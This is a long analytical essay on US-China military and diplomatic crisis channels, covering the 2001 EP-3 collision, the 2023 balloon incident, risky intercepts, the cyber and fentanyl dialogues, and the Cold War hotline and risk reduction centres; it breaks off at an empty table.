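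American officials say communication between the two militaries is improving. Alvaro Smith, Chase's successor, said in July 2026 that it was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). Smith was speaking at a celebration of the PLA's anniversary at the Chinese embassy, and was praising his own department's work.

A yearly total is weak evidence of whether a commander could get through in a particular week. The total rose in 2022, even though China suspended three sets of military talks that year.

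### The EP-3 collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001, shortly after 9 a.m. local time, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. Within half an hour, the damaged EP-3, carrying 24 Americans, landed without permission at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan.

The Americans wanted to know whether the crew were safe and to keep Chinese soldiers off an aircraft full of secret equipment. The Chinese were searching for their pilot and had a foreign military aircraft on their runway. American officials tried for hours to reach someone in authority, but a Chinese assistant foreign minister did not meet the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, until that evening, about twelve hours after the collision. By then China had settled on its position that the American aircraft was to blame.

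American representatives first saw the crew late on 3 April, more than sixty hours after the landing. The crew left China on 12 April, after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance.

The presidential hotline and the MMCA were both about three years old, and the Defense Telephone Link did not yet exist. Haenle writes that the two countries' leaders, rather than working-level crisis channels, finally defused the incident. A defence line would have given the Americans another number to call on the first day, but it might not have helped much, because even Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded all American forces in the Pacific, had to wait.

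Haenle also describes a case that went better. In 2009, Chinese fishing vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Haenle, then working at the White House, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. He argues that such successes rarely make the news, so well-known failures make the channels look worse than they are. His warning is fair, but the Impeccable was also an easier case because nobody had died and China was not holding an American crew.

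### The refused call of 2023

An American F-22 fighter shot down the Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, at 2.39 in the afternoon. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. It was 3.39 on Sunday morning in Beijing, so a delay of several hours would have meant little. But on 7 February the Pentagon announced that China had declined the call. Two days later China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

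Chinese military leaders kept refusing contact with their US counterparts long after the balloon incident. The Department of Defense records two refused calls to Wei in the first half of 2023, but does not link either to the balloon. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin because the United States had sanctioned him for buying Russian weapons. The Eastern, Southern and Northern theatre commanders ignored requests from Indo-Pacific Command. Top-level contact resumed on 21 December, when General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department.

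The refusal in February probably did little immediate harm, because the United States had already shot down the balloon. It would have mattered more if a second aircraft or a ship had been involved. The Defense Telephone Link had existed for fifteen years by then, and the Chinese side knew who was calling and why.

### Why a working line goes unanswered

Part of the difficulty is finding the right person to call. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi, commands the PLA. According to the Pentagon's 2024 description, its other members were two vice chairs, the heads of the joint staff and political departments, and the head of discipline inspection. Defense minister Dong Jun, the official counterpart of the American defense secretary, was not a member.

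Austin had tried to get around this problem in 2021 by asking three times to speak to Xu Qiliang, one of the commission's vice chairs. Chinese media complained that protocol required him to ask for Wei. Haenle finds this puzzling, because the two governments had just resolved a similar dispute before a meeting of diplomats in Tianjin. The protocol objection may have been partly an excuse.

Even if the Americans reach the right officer, that officer may not be free to answer. The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and anything its officers tell the Americans in a crisis can commit the party to a version of events. Until the leadership has decided what happened and who is to blame, an officer is safest saying nothing. Officers have to send reports up to the Central Military Commission and wait for instructions, and the first reports may be wrong. American officers also need guidance, but they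 are usually freer to make a first call before their government has settled its position.

Weak commanders are another reason to expect delay. Chinese military media use the slogan "five incapables" to criticise commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Chase cited the slogan as evidence of weakness in battle, but an officer with those failings would also struggle to respond to a call during an emergency. Purges can make the problem worse. At least fifteen senior officers and defence industry executives lost their posts between July and December 2023. Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary responsible for the region, said that such campaigns make lower-level officials avoid risk.

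Sometimes, though, China stays silent to send a message. Chase said that Chinese officials tell the Pentagon the "atmosphere" has to be right for senior meetings. The Department of War concludes that China treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward" the United States. Events in November 2024 fit this view. Dong declined to meet Austin, which was the first breakdown in such talks for a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). China still went ahead with the MMCA meetings that month, which were more practical and drew less attention.

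Chase said that working-level talks are generally less likely to be cancelled. That was true in 2024, but a year earlier China had also refused the MMCA meetings and the policy talks. Working-level talks seem more likely to continue through ordinary tension than through a serious break in relations.

Some Chinese experts defend limiting military contact with the United States. They told Haenle that talks about operational safety can look like approval of American patrols, and that reducing uncertainty can weaken deterrence. On this view, an American captain who expects a phone call to settle any collision might sail closer to China. A retired PLA officer asked Fulcrum's William Choong what the point of dialogue was while American arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance flights continued. Other Chinese experts disagree. Yang Yi, who once headed the Institute of Strategic Studies at China's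 National Defense University, has called for high-level exchanges to resume.

The argument that uncertainty deters is more convincing before a crisis than during one. Uncertainty may keep ships apart, but after a collision it leaves each side guessing whether the other intends to shoot.

How long China stays silent gives some clue to why. Chinese officials could easily have needed the twelve hours in 2001 to agree on a position, but the ten months of silence in 2023 must have been largely a choice. In the first few hours of a crisis, however, an American commander has no good way to tell whether China is slow to respond or refusing to.

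### The mechanisms that are still missing

CSIS takes the view that the United States and China have long lacked crisis management channels, and cites two experts in support. Michael Swaine, an American expert on crisis management, points out that participants in Track II talks have proposed and agreed on many crisis mechanisms, but the governments have put few into practice. The Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng argues that the lack of crisis management frameworks makes crises harder to prevent and control, and raises the risk of war.

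The balloon case complicates this diagnosis, because a channel existed and China declined to use it. Swaine and Zhang are still right that a telephone line is only part of a mechanism. The two militaries could agree in advance who answers, how quickly, and what that person may say before the leadership has taken a position. Such rules would help with a delay like the one in 2001, but not much when China's leaders have decided not to talk.

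Some subjects also lack an adequate channel. Haenle noted in 2021 that existing arrangements did little for outer space or cyberspace. In 2024, Ratner said that the PLA had explicitly refused to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal, and that talks on space and cyber risks were still not at the level the Pentagon wanted.

People disagree about how much the recent recovery has changed. The Carnegie Endowment counts better crisis management among the gains of Biden's diplomacy. But Politico concluded that the talks held in 2024 and early 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link for senior leaders or for forces at sea and in the air, according to The Watch. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems, but The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* noted that such channels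 had existed for years.

The two sides were again discussing better channels before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). In November the crisis working group was still discussing "additional channels" and faster communication. Asked that month about possible visits by the US defence secretary and the Pacific commander, China's defence ministry said the two militaries were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

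### Risky intercepts before and after the talks resumed

In an intercept, one country's aircraft approaches another's to identify or escort it. Most are routine, but between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023 the United States documented more than 180 that it called coercive and risky, according to the Pentagon report quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*. That was more than in the entire previous decade. In October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and videos of such encounters, with details of 15, according to ASPI's *China’s air and maritime coercion*.

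Late that month, a Chinese pilot approached a larger American aircraft with "uncontrolled excessive speed". Such incidents dropped off over the next two months, according to KTVZ's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*. The Pentagon's 2024 report confirms that the decline continued but gives no new total. The earlier rate was about seven or eight incidents a month, so the two-month drop is unlikely to have been chance, unless risky intercepts tend to come in clusters.

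The military talks probably did not start the decline in incidents. Incidents began to fall after late October, Biden and Xi met on 15 November, and the first senior military call did not take place until 21 December. The talks may have helped keep the numbers down in 2024, especially once MMCA meetings resumed in April.

Ratner credited the decision to publicise the incidents, together with diplomacy at very senior levels. He was closely involved in that publicity, so he was partly judging his own work. China's leaders may also have decided to calm relations before the summit, then ordered pilots to back off and allowed the talks to resume. The Pentagon believed that risky flying was centrally coordinated, which makes a single order from the top plausible.

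A before-and-after comparison can show that behaviour changed, but not which of several simultaneous events changed it. American allies are a rough comparison group. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter fired flares in the path of an Australian helicopter over the Yellow Sea, and Ratner said that Chinese pressure on allies remained intense. If Chinese pilots had just become more careful, allied crews should have benefited too. The difference suggests a political decision about the United States, which could have resulted from the summit, the publicity, the prospect of talks or some mixture.

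Intercepts were already rising before China suspended military talks in August 2022, so the suspension cannot have started the rise. But many routine talks had been dormant since 2020, so there was no recent period of normal contact to compare it with. The earlier rise therefore also doesn't settle whether losing talks leads to more intercepts. Monthly intercept figures, adjusted for the number of American flights, would allow a better test.

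## Why governments cut channels, and whether the talks achieved anything

The intercept figures don't show whether military talks made pilots more careful. American critics also question whether the civilian dialogues achieved anything, and under Trump that doubt became a reason to end them. Beijing often suspends talks for the opposite reason, since it tends to choose the ones that American officials value.

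### The American case against talking

According to Hass's Brookings paper, the first Trump administration gave up most dialogue for four reasons. Officials thought that China was too far from American values and interests for diplomacy to influence it, and that meetings gave the Communist Party undeserved legitimacy. They also believed that earlier administrations had been "suckers" for talks without results. Finally, they thought they already understood China's intentions and had little to learn by asking.

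The Trump Administration's *U.S. Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2020) says the United States "sees no value in engaging with Beijing for symbolism and pageantry" and will not meet Chinese demands for the right "atmosphere" before talks. Yet the same document commits Washington to keeping channels open to reduce risks and manage crises. Its objection to talks without tangible results would not by itself justify closing channels for preventing accidents.

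Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar case against Joe Biden's diplomacy. Writing in the Wall Street Journal, Gallagher (2023) accused Biden of reviving an approach that had failed for thirty years. His main complaint was about what the United States concedes before a meeting starts. "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table," he wrote, in a passage that Larison quotes in *Gallagher's Zombie Militarism*. Once at the table, he argued, officials need "deliverables" to justify the trip, so they concede more. A month later he told the committee that good policies were stuck between agencies, "apparent sacrifices on the altar of engagement".

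This could easily happen. An official who has spent months arranging a visit will not want another department to announce sanctions the week before. But policies stall between agencies for many reasons, and in 2023 Washington kept its sanctions on Defense Minister Li Shangfu even though he refused to meet the American defense secretary because of them. The Carnegie Endowment study says that the Biden White House did not treat dialogue as a concession and combined it with export controls on advanced technology. Larison replies that Gallagher offers only "mindless aggressive posturing" instead, which doesn't answer the point about concessions.

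Critics also charge that talks buy time for Beijing. In *No Substitute for Victory*, Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, warned that Biden's approach risked "emphasizing processes over outcomes". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in Biden's White House, replied that "intensified diplomacy" had helped to reduce the risk of escalation. In *What Does America Want from China?*, Pottinger and Gallagher answered that there was plenty of escalation in Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea, and that a détente-like policy gave China time to escape its economic troubles. Their examples only partly answer Doshi, because talks between Washington and Beijing could make a collision between American and Chinese ships less dangerous even if they failed to stop a war in Ukraine.

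Hass accepts some of the criticism, describing many senior exchanges as "sterile presentations of well-worn talking points". But he argues that dialogue is not a gift from one side to the other, and that nobody should judge it solely by what each meeting produces. He also explains why cutting it can be tempting. Politicians in both parties have accused presidents of the other party of "coddling dictators", and frequent meetings made Japan worry that Washington was putting China first. A president has to defend a dialogue at home and reassure allies about it, but may face no visible consequences for years after letting it lapse.

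### Why Beijing suspends talks

The clearest case of a government suspending talks as punishment came in August 2022, when the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight measures after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. According to The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022), China was cancelling engagement on the issues that the Biden administration cared about most. American officials complained that stopping climate talks punished the whole world. At a briefing on 10 August, Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the measure part of China's "legitimate and reasonable countermeasures".

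Suspending talks is an attractive penalty for Beijing because it costs Chinese companies nothing directly, carries less risk than a military response, and is easy to reverse. China can also present resuming the talks as a concession, even though this only restores what it had suspended. But China loses the channel too, and may need it before it is ready to resume.

China was cutting off contacts long before 2022. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives an example from 1999, when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, refused Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. But Beijing often negotiates new channels once a crisis has passed. For example, the talks that led to the presidential hotline began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the crisis communications group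 dates from 2020, a year of expulsions and consulate closures.

Freeman and McFarland infer that Chinese leaders value these negotiations as a way to repair relations but are sceptical about using the resulting lines in an emergency. If so, a new agreement is better evidence of the state of relations when it is signed than of whether anyone will answer a call later.

### The Chinese objection to crisis rules

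Chinese experts told Haenle that safety talks can look like approval of American patrols, and Chinese officials are similarly wary of safety rules. In May 2023 a Chinese fighter flew directly in front of the nose of an American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea, according to PBS's *China defends its actions in warship incident involving U.S., Canada*. When the head of a research institute asked Li Shangfu about such incidents at a conference soon afterwards, Li asked why they all happened near China. He advised foreign forces to "mind your own business" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and said that codes of conduct were not enough and that the best way to prevent accidents was for those forces to stay away.

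Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, writes in Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that, from Beijing's perspective, a code for military encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". In this view, the code would let the American navy control the risks of its operations near China and so continue them more comfortably. Hu says there are more than ten encounters a day in waters around China.

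The Chinese crisis expert Zhang Tuosheng makes a related complaint in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025). He writes that China cannot accept an American approach of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management", and gives Pelosi's visit as an example.

Both scholars still support crisis management. Zhang wants both governments to use their hotlines more often and with less delay. Hu suggests that the two militaries begin with rules for the open ocean, away from disputed waters, and extend those rules closer to China after practising together.

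The record does not support the seat-belt argument very well. If the lack of rules and talks discouraged American operations, they should have declined while China was refusing most military contact. But American aircraft kept flying near China in 2022 and 2023, as the intercepts of those years show. The flights might have increased further with better safety arrangements, though Hu gives no figures to suggest this. China also has people to protect, since the only person killed in the 2001 collision was the Chinese pilot.

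Some Chinese writing raises a harder problem because it treats escalation as useful. Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University wrote in 2018 that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict," in one of the texts that Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow discuss in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*. Amanda Hsiao takes this to mean that, for Chen, crisis management means advancing Chinese interests without starting a war, and may require a show of force. On that reading, a call that calmed both sides on the first day would come too early. Joel Wuthnow notes that Chen and the other writers are civilian academics, so China's generals may think differently.

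Beijing has found crisis communication useful when it feared attack itself. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials misread American actions as a possible plan to strike Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). American officials used defence channels to say that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland say unofficial talks had helped convey China's fears to the Pentagon. They contrast this with Beijing's refusal to take the call after the 2023 balloon incident, when it had less to learn from answering.

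### Commercial cyber theft

The 2015 agreement on hacking is often cited as proof that talks with China can work. Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack businesses to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the benefit of their own companies, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. The promise, as worded in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), does not cover espionage for military or political purposes. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers were to review the speed and quality of those answers twice a year, and a hotline would handle problems with the requests.

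The American security company FireEye examined 72 hacking groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) found that break-ins at organisations in the United States and 25 other countries began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. They fell further just before Xi's visit in September 2015, possibly because the groups held back to avoid bad publicity. From then until June 2016, 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

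The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* describes the fall as "coinciding" with the agreement, which fits the later drop better than the start of the decline. The likely causes FireEye lists include Xi's military reforms, his campaign against officials who misused state resources, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and pressure from Washington, which indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and considered sanctions in 2015. Lawfare reads FireEye's report as giving most of the credit to Xi's reforms, but Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, told Fortune (2016) that the different pressures "all contributed to a positive result".

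China had suspended its participation in the cyber working group in protest at the May 2014 indictments. The decline in hacking began at about the same time, so dialogue is unlikely to have started it. The 2015 cyber agreement may still have prolonged the decline by giving both governments a definition of unacceptable theft and offering Beijing a way to avoid sanctions. In June 2016 an American official said that the second round of follow-up talks had gone well, though Washington was not ready to say that China was fully complying.

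The promise did not hold. China repeated it in 2017 and 2018, but late in 2018 the United States and a dozen other countries blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for stealing business secrets around the world. Gallagher counts the agreement as a failure, which seems right about the long run, but FireEye's figures cannot settle what happened in 2015 and 2016. The company could count only the intrusions it detected, so it could have mistaken more careful hackers for ones who had stopped.

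### Fentanyl and the chemicals behind it

Talks have a better record on narcotics, although the most important promise came at a presidential dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018, when Xi told Trump that China would control all forms of fentanyl. Banning the whole family of drugs matters because chemists can otherwise alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the new version legally. The rules took effect in May 2019. A year later, the Trump Administration reported that police agencies in the two countries were sharing intelligence and that American officials were working with China's postal agencies to track small parcels. The report is useful evidence because in the same document the administration dismissed meetings held for pageantry.

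The law enforcement dialogue had met only once, fourteen months before the dinner, so the presidents did not need a network of active dialogues to reach the agreement, though carrying it out required police and postal officials.

Traffickers adapted by buying ingredients in China and making fentanyl in Mexico, so the 2019 ban covered less of the trade. Washington blamed Beijing for not doing enough, and cooperation was already strained when China suspended it in 2022, according to ABC 17 News' *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues, sanctions Pelosi*. The two sides met again in January 2024 with a different agenda. The White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) lists precursor chemicals, pill presses and money laundering, and the American delegation included Treasury and law enforcement officials.

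China's new drug controls later that year are among the better results of the rebuilt network, and the Carnegie Endowment counts renewed cooperation on fentanyl among Biden's tangible gains. But the two presidents, who both wanted steadier relations, had already agreed to cooperate at the Woodside summit. Beijing might have tightened some controls without a working group, as it did in 2019. The group more likely helped officials choose which chemicals and machines to control. It is uncertain how many American lives the controls saved, since deaths also depend on demand, treatment and suppliers in Mexico.

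### Economic promises

The case against the talks is strongest on economic promises. The Trump Administration wrote that the United States had "failed since 2003" to use regular, high-level dialogues to persuade China to keep its economic commitments. The South China Morning Post reported that most observers saw the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) as an imperfect mechanism without significant outcomes, though it mentioned two results, a hotline between the presidents' special representatives in 2013 and a promise on the exchange rate in 2015.

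Under that promise, China would intervene in currency markets only in very limited conditions. Americans had complained for years that China bought dollars to keep its currency, the renminbi, cheap and its exports competitive. But by 2015 money was leaving China, and after a devaluation that August the central bank sold dollars to hold the renminbi up. The practice that had angered American manufacturers did stop, but mainly because the outflow of money meant China no longer needed to hold its currency down.

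The Trump administration instead imposed tariffs, then signed the Phase One agreement with China in January 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, and the White House called the commitments "fully enforceable". China fell far short of the target, though the pandemic disrupted both years. The agreement also depended on regular talks, and its six-monthly reviews were already behind schedule by August 2020. Pressure therefore produced a more specific promise than the S&ED usually did, but it did not get China to keep it.

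### Did fewer channels worsen relations?

Where the order of events is clear, relations usually worsened first and the channel closed afterwards. The Trump administration dropped the 2017 economic dialogue after complaining that China was not sincere about reform. According to Tiezzi, China then ended the diplomatic and security dialogue because the United States had sanctioned the Chinese military for buying Russian arms and approved an arms sale to Taiwan. In 2022, China suspended talks days after Pelosi visited Taiwan.

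Regular talks did not stop relations from worsening either. Ministers held the S&ED every year from 2009 to 2016, while China built islands in the South China Sea and came to see the American "pivot to Asia" as a campaign of containment. Tiezzi observes that the yearly dialogues "weren't enough to stop the downward spiral". Relations might have worsened faster without them, but nobody can test that.

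The loss of channels could still do harm once relations were bad. Hass judges that missing channels were probably "a contributing factor" in the breakdown rather than its cause, though he says how much they contributed is open to debate. He describes areas of cooperation vanishing and both governments becoming less able to manage friction. The false alarm of 2020 may be an example. International Crisis Group reports that the leaders of the two defence ministries had no contact from August 2020 until April 2022, so Beijing had less information for judging what American forces were doing. But other officials got through and corrected the mistake, which is evidence for keeping several lines open.

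Testing whether the talks achieved anything would require channels that closed for reasons unrelated to politics. The pandemic is the closest case, because it stopped most travel. But it also started a bitter dispute about the virus, and the main dialogues had already ended, so it doesn't help separate the effect of not talking from the effect of hostility.

Hass also concludes that the dialogues were generally better at preventing clashes than at producing cooperation. The cyber and economic cases fit his view that they were weaker at producing cooperation, though the narcotics case is a partial exception. Whether they prevented clashes is harder to check, since a clash that never happens leaves little evidence. Hass could observe the dialogues closely from the White House, but he was also assessing work he had helped to do. If he is right, the S&ED's poor economic record is a reason to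 expect less from large cooperative dialogues, but it is weak evidence about whether to keep a channel for avoiding accidents.

### Which channels last

Narrow scope seems to help a channel survive. The notification arrangement between the two militaries stayed in use through 2023. Hass described two channels as still working in 2020, after contact between the presidents had gone cold, and one of them dealt only with carrying out a trade agreement. Officials in such talks have fewer subjects to disagree about, and newspapers are less likely to report their meetings as a sign of friendship or weakness.

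Fixed dates also help, because nobody has to ask for a meeting as a favour, but they offer limited protection. The S&ED had met on schedule for eight years when Trump replaced it, and the 2015 cyber talks were supposed to take place twice a year. Zhang argues that the value of these mechanisms depends on whether they last and produce practical results, rather than on how many there are.

China cancelled the military maritime talks in 2022, even though they had a narrow subject and a regular schedule. The talks were probably less valuable to China than to the United States, since Beijing saw safety rules partly as a service to American forces. A government has less reason to suspend a channel when it would lose something itself. Hu's proposal to start on the open ocean might give China a reason to keep talking, because rules there would protect Chinese crews without seeming to endorse American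 patrols near China.

A low profile may matter as much as any of these features, because walking out of a meeting that nobody is watching sends a weak signal. Freeman and McFarland point to the talks the US and China began in the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other and President Dwight Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. The meetings were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches", but the two governments quietly kept them going until Henry Kissinger went to China in 1971.

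## What Cold War crisis communication did, and where the comparison fails

The best-documented crisis channels between two hostile powers are those the United States and the Soviet Union built from 1963 onwards. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that many experts think Washington could realistically set up a similar line to Beijing. But the US-Soviet channels began in unusual circumstances, just after the leaders of both countries had come close to nuclear war while waiting hours for each other's letters.

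### The delays of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a private letter that pointed towards a settlement. A messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 p.m. (9.43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it and dated their telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time, as the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) shows. A note in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) records that the White House received the text at 9.15 p.m. Washington time. The letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House, and the embassy's work on it accounts for little more than two of those hours.

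The next day Radio Moscow broadcast a tougher message, in which Khrushchev demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. In White House recordings from 27 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asks which of two contradictory Soviet statements came first, the private letter or a message to the UN secretary-general. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Kennedy warned that taking time to find a way out was "very risky" and that the situation might get out of control. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy sent such cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger.

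By the end of the crisis, both leaders were relying on the news media because the media were faster than their diplomats. The White House gave Kennedy's reply of 27 October to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy, as *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962) records. When Khrushchev announced over the radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, Kennedy answered before the official text had reached him, according to the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962). But a secret concession could not be broadcast, so Kennedy's promise to take US missiles out of Turkey had to go through Dobrynin.

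### How the hotline worked

American officials raised the idea of a direct link in 1958 without success. They proposed it again on 12 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet government accepted on 5 April 1963. The two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June and opened the line on 30 August, according to Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*. The memorandum was their first bilateral arms control agreement.

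The hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, not a red telephone. Its designers chose text because they feared that a listener might misinterpret speech, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators worked at the receiving end. Text also gave the recipient time to think and an exact record to show advisers.

An operator typed each message into a machine that scrambled it with random characters from a punched paper tape. The receiving terminal held an identical tape, and operators used each tape only once. This made the code practically unbreakable, and neither government had to show the other its secret ciphers. The signal travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, on the Federation of American Scientists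 website, provides for interruptions to the cable. A radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup, which was a sensible precaution because a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland both cut the cable.

Operators tested the hotline every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They sent neutral passages, often from literature, so that nobody would mistake a test for a political signal. The Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) states that each government also had to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. According to FAS, the American negotiators wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies moving too fast for normal consultation.

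The two governments have modernised the line several times. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits and kept the original circuits running until the new ones came into operation in 1978, as FAS's *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link* required. Fax machines replaced the teleprinters by 1986, and a computer network for email followed in 2008. Several analysts doubted that the line would survive the start of a nuclear war. Miller reports that the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that it could not keep the two capitals connected throughout a nuclear exchange.

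### The hotline in three wars

Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and McNamara later recalled having to get the line extended to the White House. The two sides exchanged twenty messages during the war.

On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet forces nearby would not mistake them for an attack. The hotline's designers had hoped it would prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

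Two days later the exchange was much less friendly. Johnson assured Kosygin that Israel was stopping its operations in Syria, but Kosygin replied that his own information did not confirm this. He threatened military action and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. But Kosygin could have made the same threat through an ambassador, and a slower warning might have reached Johnson after Soviet forces had begun to move.

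During the 1971 India-Pakistan war, the White House used the hotline for coercion. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure".

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides. By most accounts the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The most dangerous message of the war came the next night, in a letter from Brezhnev threatening to send Soviet troops to the region alone if Washington would not join him. Dobrynin read it to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone, not the hotline. American officials then put their forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. They did not explain the alert to Moscow, because they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice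 it and worry.

### Accidents and encounters at sea

The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not oblige them to report anything. The two governments added some duties in the accidents agreement, which they signed on 30 September 1971 along with the satellite upgrade. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both countries were building warning systems that could raise false alarms.

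Each government promised to tell the other immediately about an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to report immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk, and to give notice of missile launches that would travel beyond its territory towards the other country. Urgent reports would go over the hotline. In practice each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report, so the agreement relied on both being willing to admit embarrassing mistakes.

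The 1972 naval agreement came from many smaller scares. American and Soviet warships routinely followed each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The US government proposed talks in 1968, the Soviets agreed in 1970, and the navies did much of the negotiating.

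The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each navy sent its complaints through the other's naval attaché. Once a year, officers from both sides met to review the incidents, often with photographs and film.

American naval officials counted more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty in the year to June 1983. The officials themselves decided what counted as serious, and relations had improved in the early 1970s for other reasons. But by 1983 the Soviet navy was larger and relations were very poor, so one would have expected more incidents. The figures are therefore some of the better evidence that a confidence-building measure can change behaviour.

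The agreement worked less well when the two countries disagreed about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters off Crimea. The governments settled that dispute in 1989 with a separate joint statement on the law of passage.

### The risk reduction centres

The hotline was little help in the scares of 1983. On 26 September a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to pass on the alarm. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. American leaders did not know how frightened the Soviet leadership was, so they had no reason to send a reassuring message.

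Senator Sam Nunn and Senator John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement as navy secretary, had already proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. They also wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and handle nuclear terrorism. The agreement that the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was narrower. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), CIA reports suggest that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

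The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. They mainly exchange notifications that other agreements require, such as notice of a missile launch or the removal of a bomber from service. Negotiators settle the format of each notification in advance, so officials do not need a minister's approval to send one. American staff immediately translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies that need them. Staff at both centres test the line together every two hours.

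The centres handled 1,800 messages in their first year. The New START treaty of 2010, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, later produced much of the traffic between them:

| Year | New START notifications from the US | New START notifications from Russia |
|---|---|---|
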